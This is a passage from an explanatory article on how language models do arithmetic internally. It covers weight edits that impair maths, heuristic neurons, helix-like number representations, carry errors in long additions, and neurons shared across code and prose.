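| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Maths performance fell more than factual recall, which is surprising if models answer maths questions with a general method. In one example, the edited model kept the plan but got one sum wrong. The problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original model's word for word, including the correct products 80 and 160, until it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. This is a selected example, and other answers changed more, but the edit also left computer science scores at about 26% while maths scores on the same test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

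Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or may calculate them with specialized components that few other texts need. Both mechanisms would have low average curvature, so the edit alone doesn't show which is right. The results for facts suggest a test. The edit barely affected common facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest kind, such as the head of a company, dropped by 78%. If the model had memorized its sums, common sums should survive the edit better than equally difficult rare ones.

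The influence scores for Command R give extra weight to these low-curvature directions, because the influence formula includes the inverse curvature. If a Command R model recalled its sums through those directions, the scores should be good at identifying the documents responsible. Those documents could still rank low if the model already predicted the digits with near certainty.

### How models add

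Other researchers have examined the calculation itself. Much of it takes place in *neurons*, units in the feed-forward layers that activate for certain inputs and make certain outputs more likely.

#### Many simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 and two older model families on prompts such as "226 - 68 =", which the models had to answer in one token without writing any steps. They replaced activations with those from a different problem to find which parts of the model mattered. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to calculate the answers.

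Of these neurons, 91% followed a recognizable rule. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number or to a certain remainder. Each rule makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but together they can identify it. For 226 - 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If another rule limits the result to numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a second, narrower range could leave only 158.

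Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these rules by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorized table. Such a heuristic covers thousands of sums, so it generalizes much further than a stored answer, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result.

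The rules also developed gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest training checkpoint with good arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues found no competing mechanism. The model may have had a table of sums before then, but it didn't need one to reach good accuracy later.

#### Numbers on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more orderly mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In the three models they studied, the representation of a number resembles a helix. It contains the number's approximate size and its position on dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. To add 37 and 25, the model can turn the ten-unit dial by 7 and then by 5, which leaves it at 2, the last digit of 62. The hundred-unit dial ends at 62.

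A position on a dial is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle. Turning the dial means adding angles, and a network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y - sin x · sin y

When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from a number's representation, the model did about as badly as when they removed the whole representation. This supports their claim that models use the helix for addition. The helix explained division and multiplication by 1.5 less well, so models may use something else for those operations.

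A dial works for any pair of numbers, whether or not the pair occurred in training, so it is much closer to a method than to a lookup table. But the three models used it imprecisely, with accuracies of 77.2%, 80.5% and 98.0% on sums of two numbers below 100.

The two descriptions may overlap, since a neuron that activates when a result ends in 8 is in effect responding to a feature that repeats every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of the mechanism, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified account of how models do arithmetic.

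#### Errors in the carry

Longer sums provide better evidence against a table of stored answers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. There are more than 10^29 such problems, so the model can't have stored the answers.

The model writes the sum from left to right, so it needs the carry for each digit before it has written the digits to the right. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, rounded down to 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

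Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal state reflects this continuous quantity. They propose that the model estimates the quantity with some noise, so errors occur mainly when the true value is close to a whole number. At 0.98, for example, the true carry is 0, but a slight overestimate makes it 1. The model generally added the column itself correctly, and most wrong digits were off by one. When the model wrote a wrong digit, a small classifier trained on its internal state could often still recover the correct digit.

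These errors look like the result of a correct procedure with an unreliable part. The procedure could include some recall, since three digits combine in only 1,000 ways and the model could store every column sum. The model can't have recalled the carry this way, because the carry depends on every column to the right.

#### The same neurons in code and words

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbolic expressions, lines of Python and word problems. A small group of neurons was important in all three formats, and these neurons mostly followed the same kind of rule in each. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers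 in addition and subtraction.

This figure overstates how close the model was to solving the problem in the second format. The copied activations came from a run in which the model had already worked out the same sum, so they probably contained the answer. The result still shows that later parts of the model use these neurons in the same way whatever the format. Failures in a new format may therefore arise earlier, when the model extracts the numbers and the operation from the text.

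Shared neurons also help explain why code was prominent in the Command R rankings. If the same neurons do arithmetic in Python and in English, training on code that contains many sums can improve the arithmetic in a prose answer. The influence scores cover the feed-forward layers, where these neurons are located.

### How a learned method can be brittle

A model can train on documents that show a general method without fully learning it. A page of worked subtractions shows a procedure for numbers of any length, but pretraining only teaches the model to predict the digits on that page and others like it. Rules that work for most numbers up to a thousand will predict those digits nearly as well as the full procedure. For example, the 152M model in *MathaMAGICal* could not reliably add numbers outside the range it was trained on, and the larger Command R model depended on the unknown in an equation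 being called x.

If models do arithmetic with heuristics, that could also explain why the answers to intermediate steps rarely appear in the most influential documents for maths questions. Thousands of different sums strengthen a rule such as "the result ends in 8". A document containing 7 - 4 = 3 would add very little to such a rule, hardly more than one containing 17 - 4 = 13. Many influential documents should then contain similar operations on other numbers, which is the label Command R+ most often gave to the documents for the arithmetic questions. The missing answers are then evidence against a stored table, as Ruis and colleagues argue, but they do not show that the model learned the method a textbook would teach.

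A model can also fail on a long solution because it calculates a step wrongly, even when its method is right. In the sheep problem, the edited model set out the steps correctly but got a sum wrong. The documents that show how to find a slope help explain how a model can choose and order its steps, and the heuristic neurons help explain why it sometimes gets one wrong. Changing the number base in a test leaves the order of the steps the same but makes many of the rules for calculating them wrong.

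Researchers could test this explanation on Pythia-6.9B, because its training data are public and Nikankin and colleagues have already identified its heuristic neurons. Chen and colleagues scored training samples by their effect on induction heads instead of on an answer, and the same approach should work for a group of neurons. The influential samples should contain many different sums that fit a heuristic if the model learned it from many sums, but should repeat the same few sums if the neurons mainly store frequent results.
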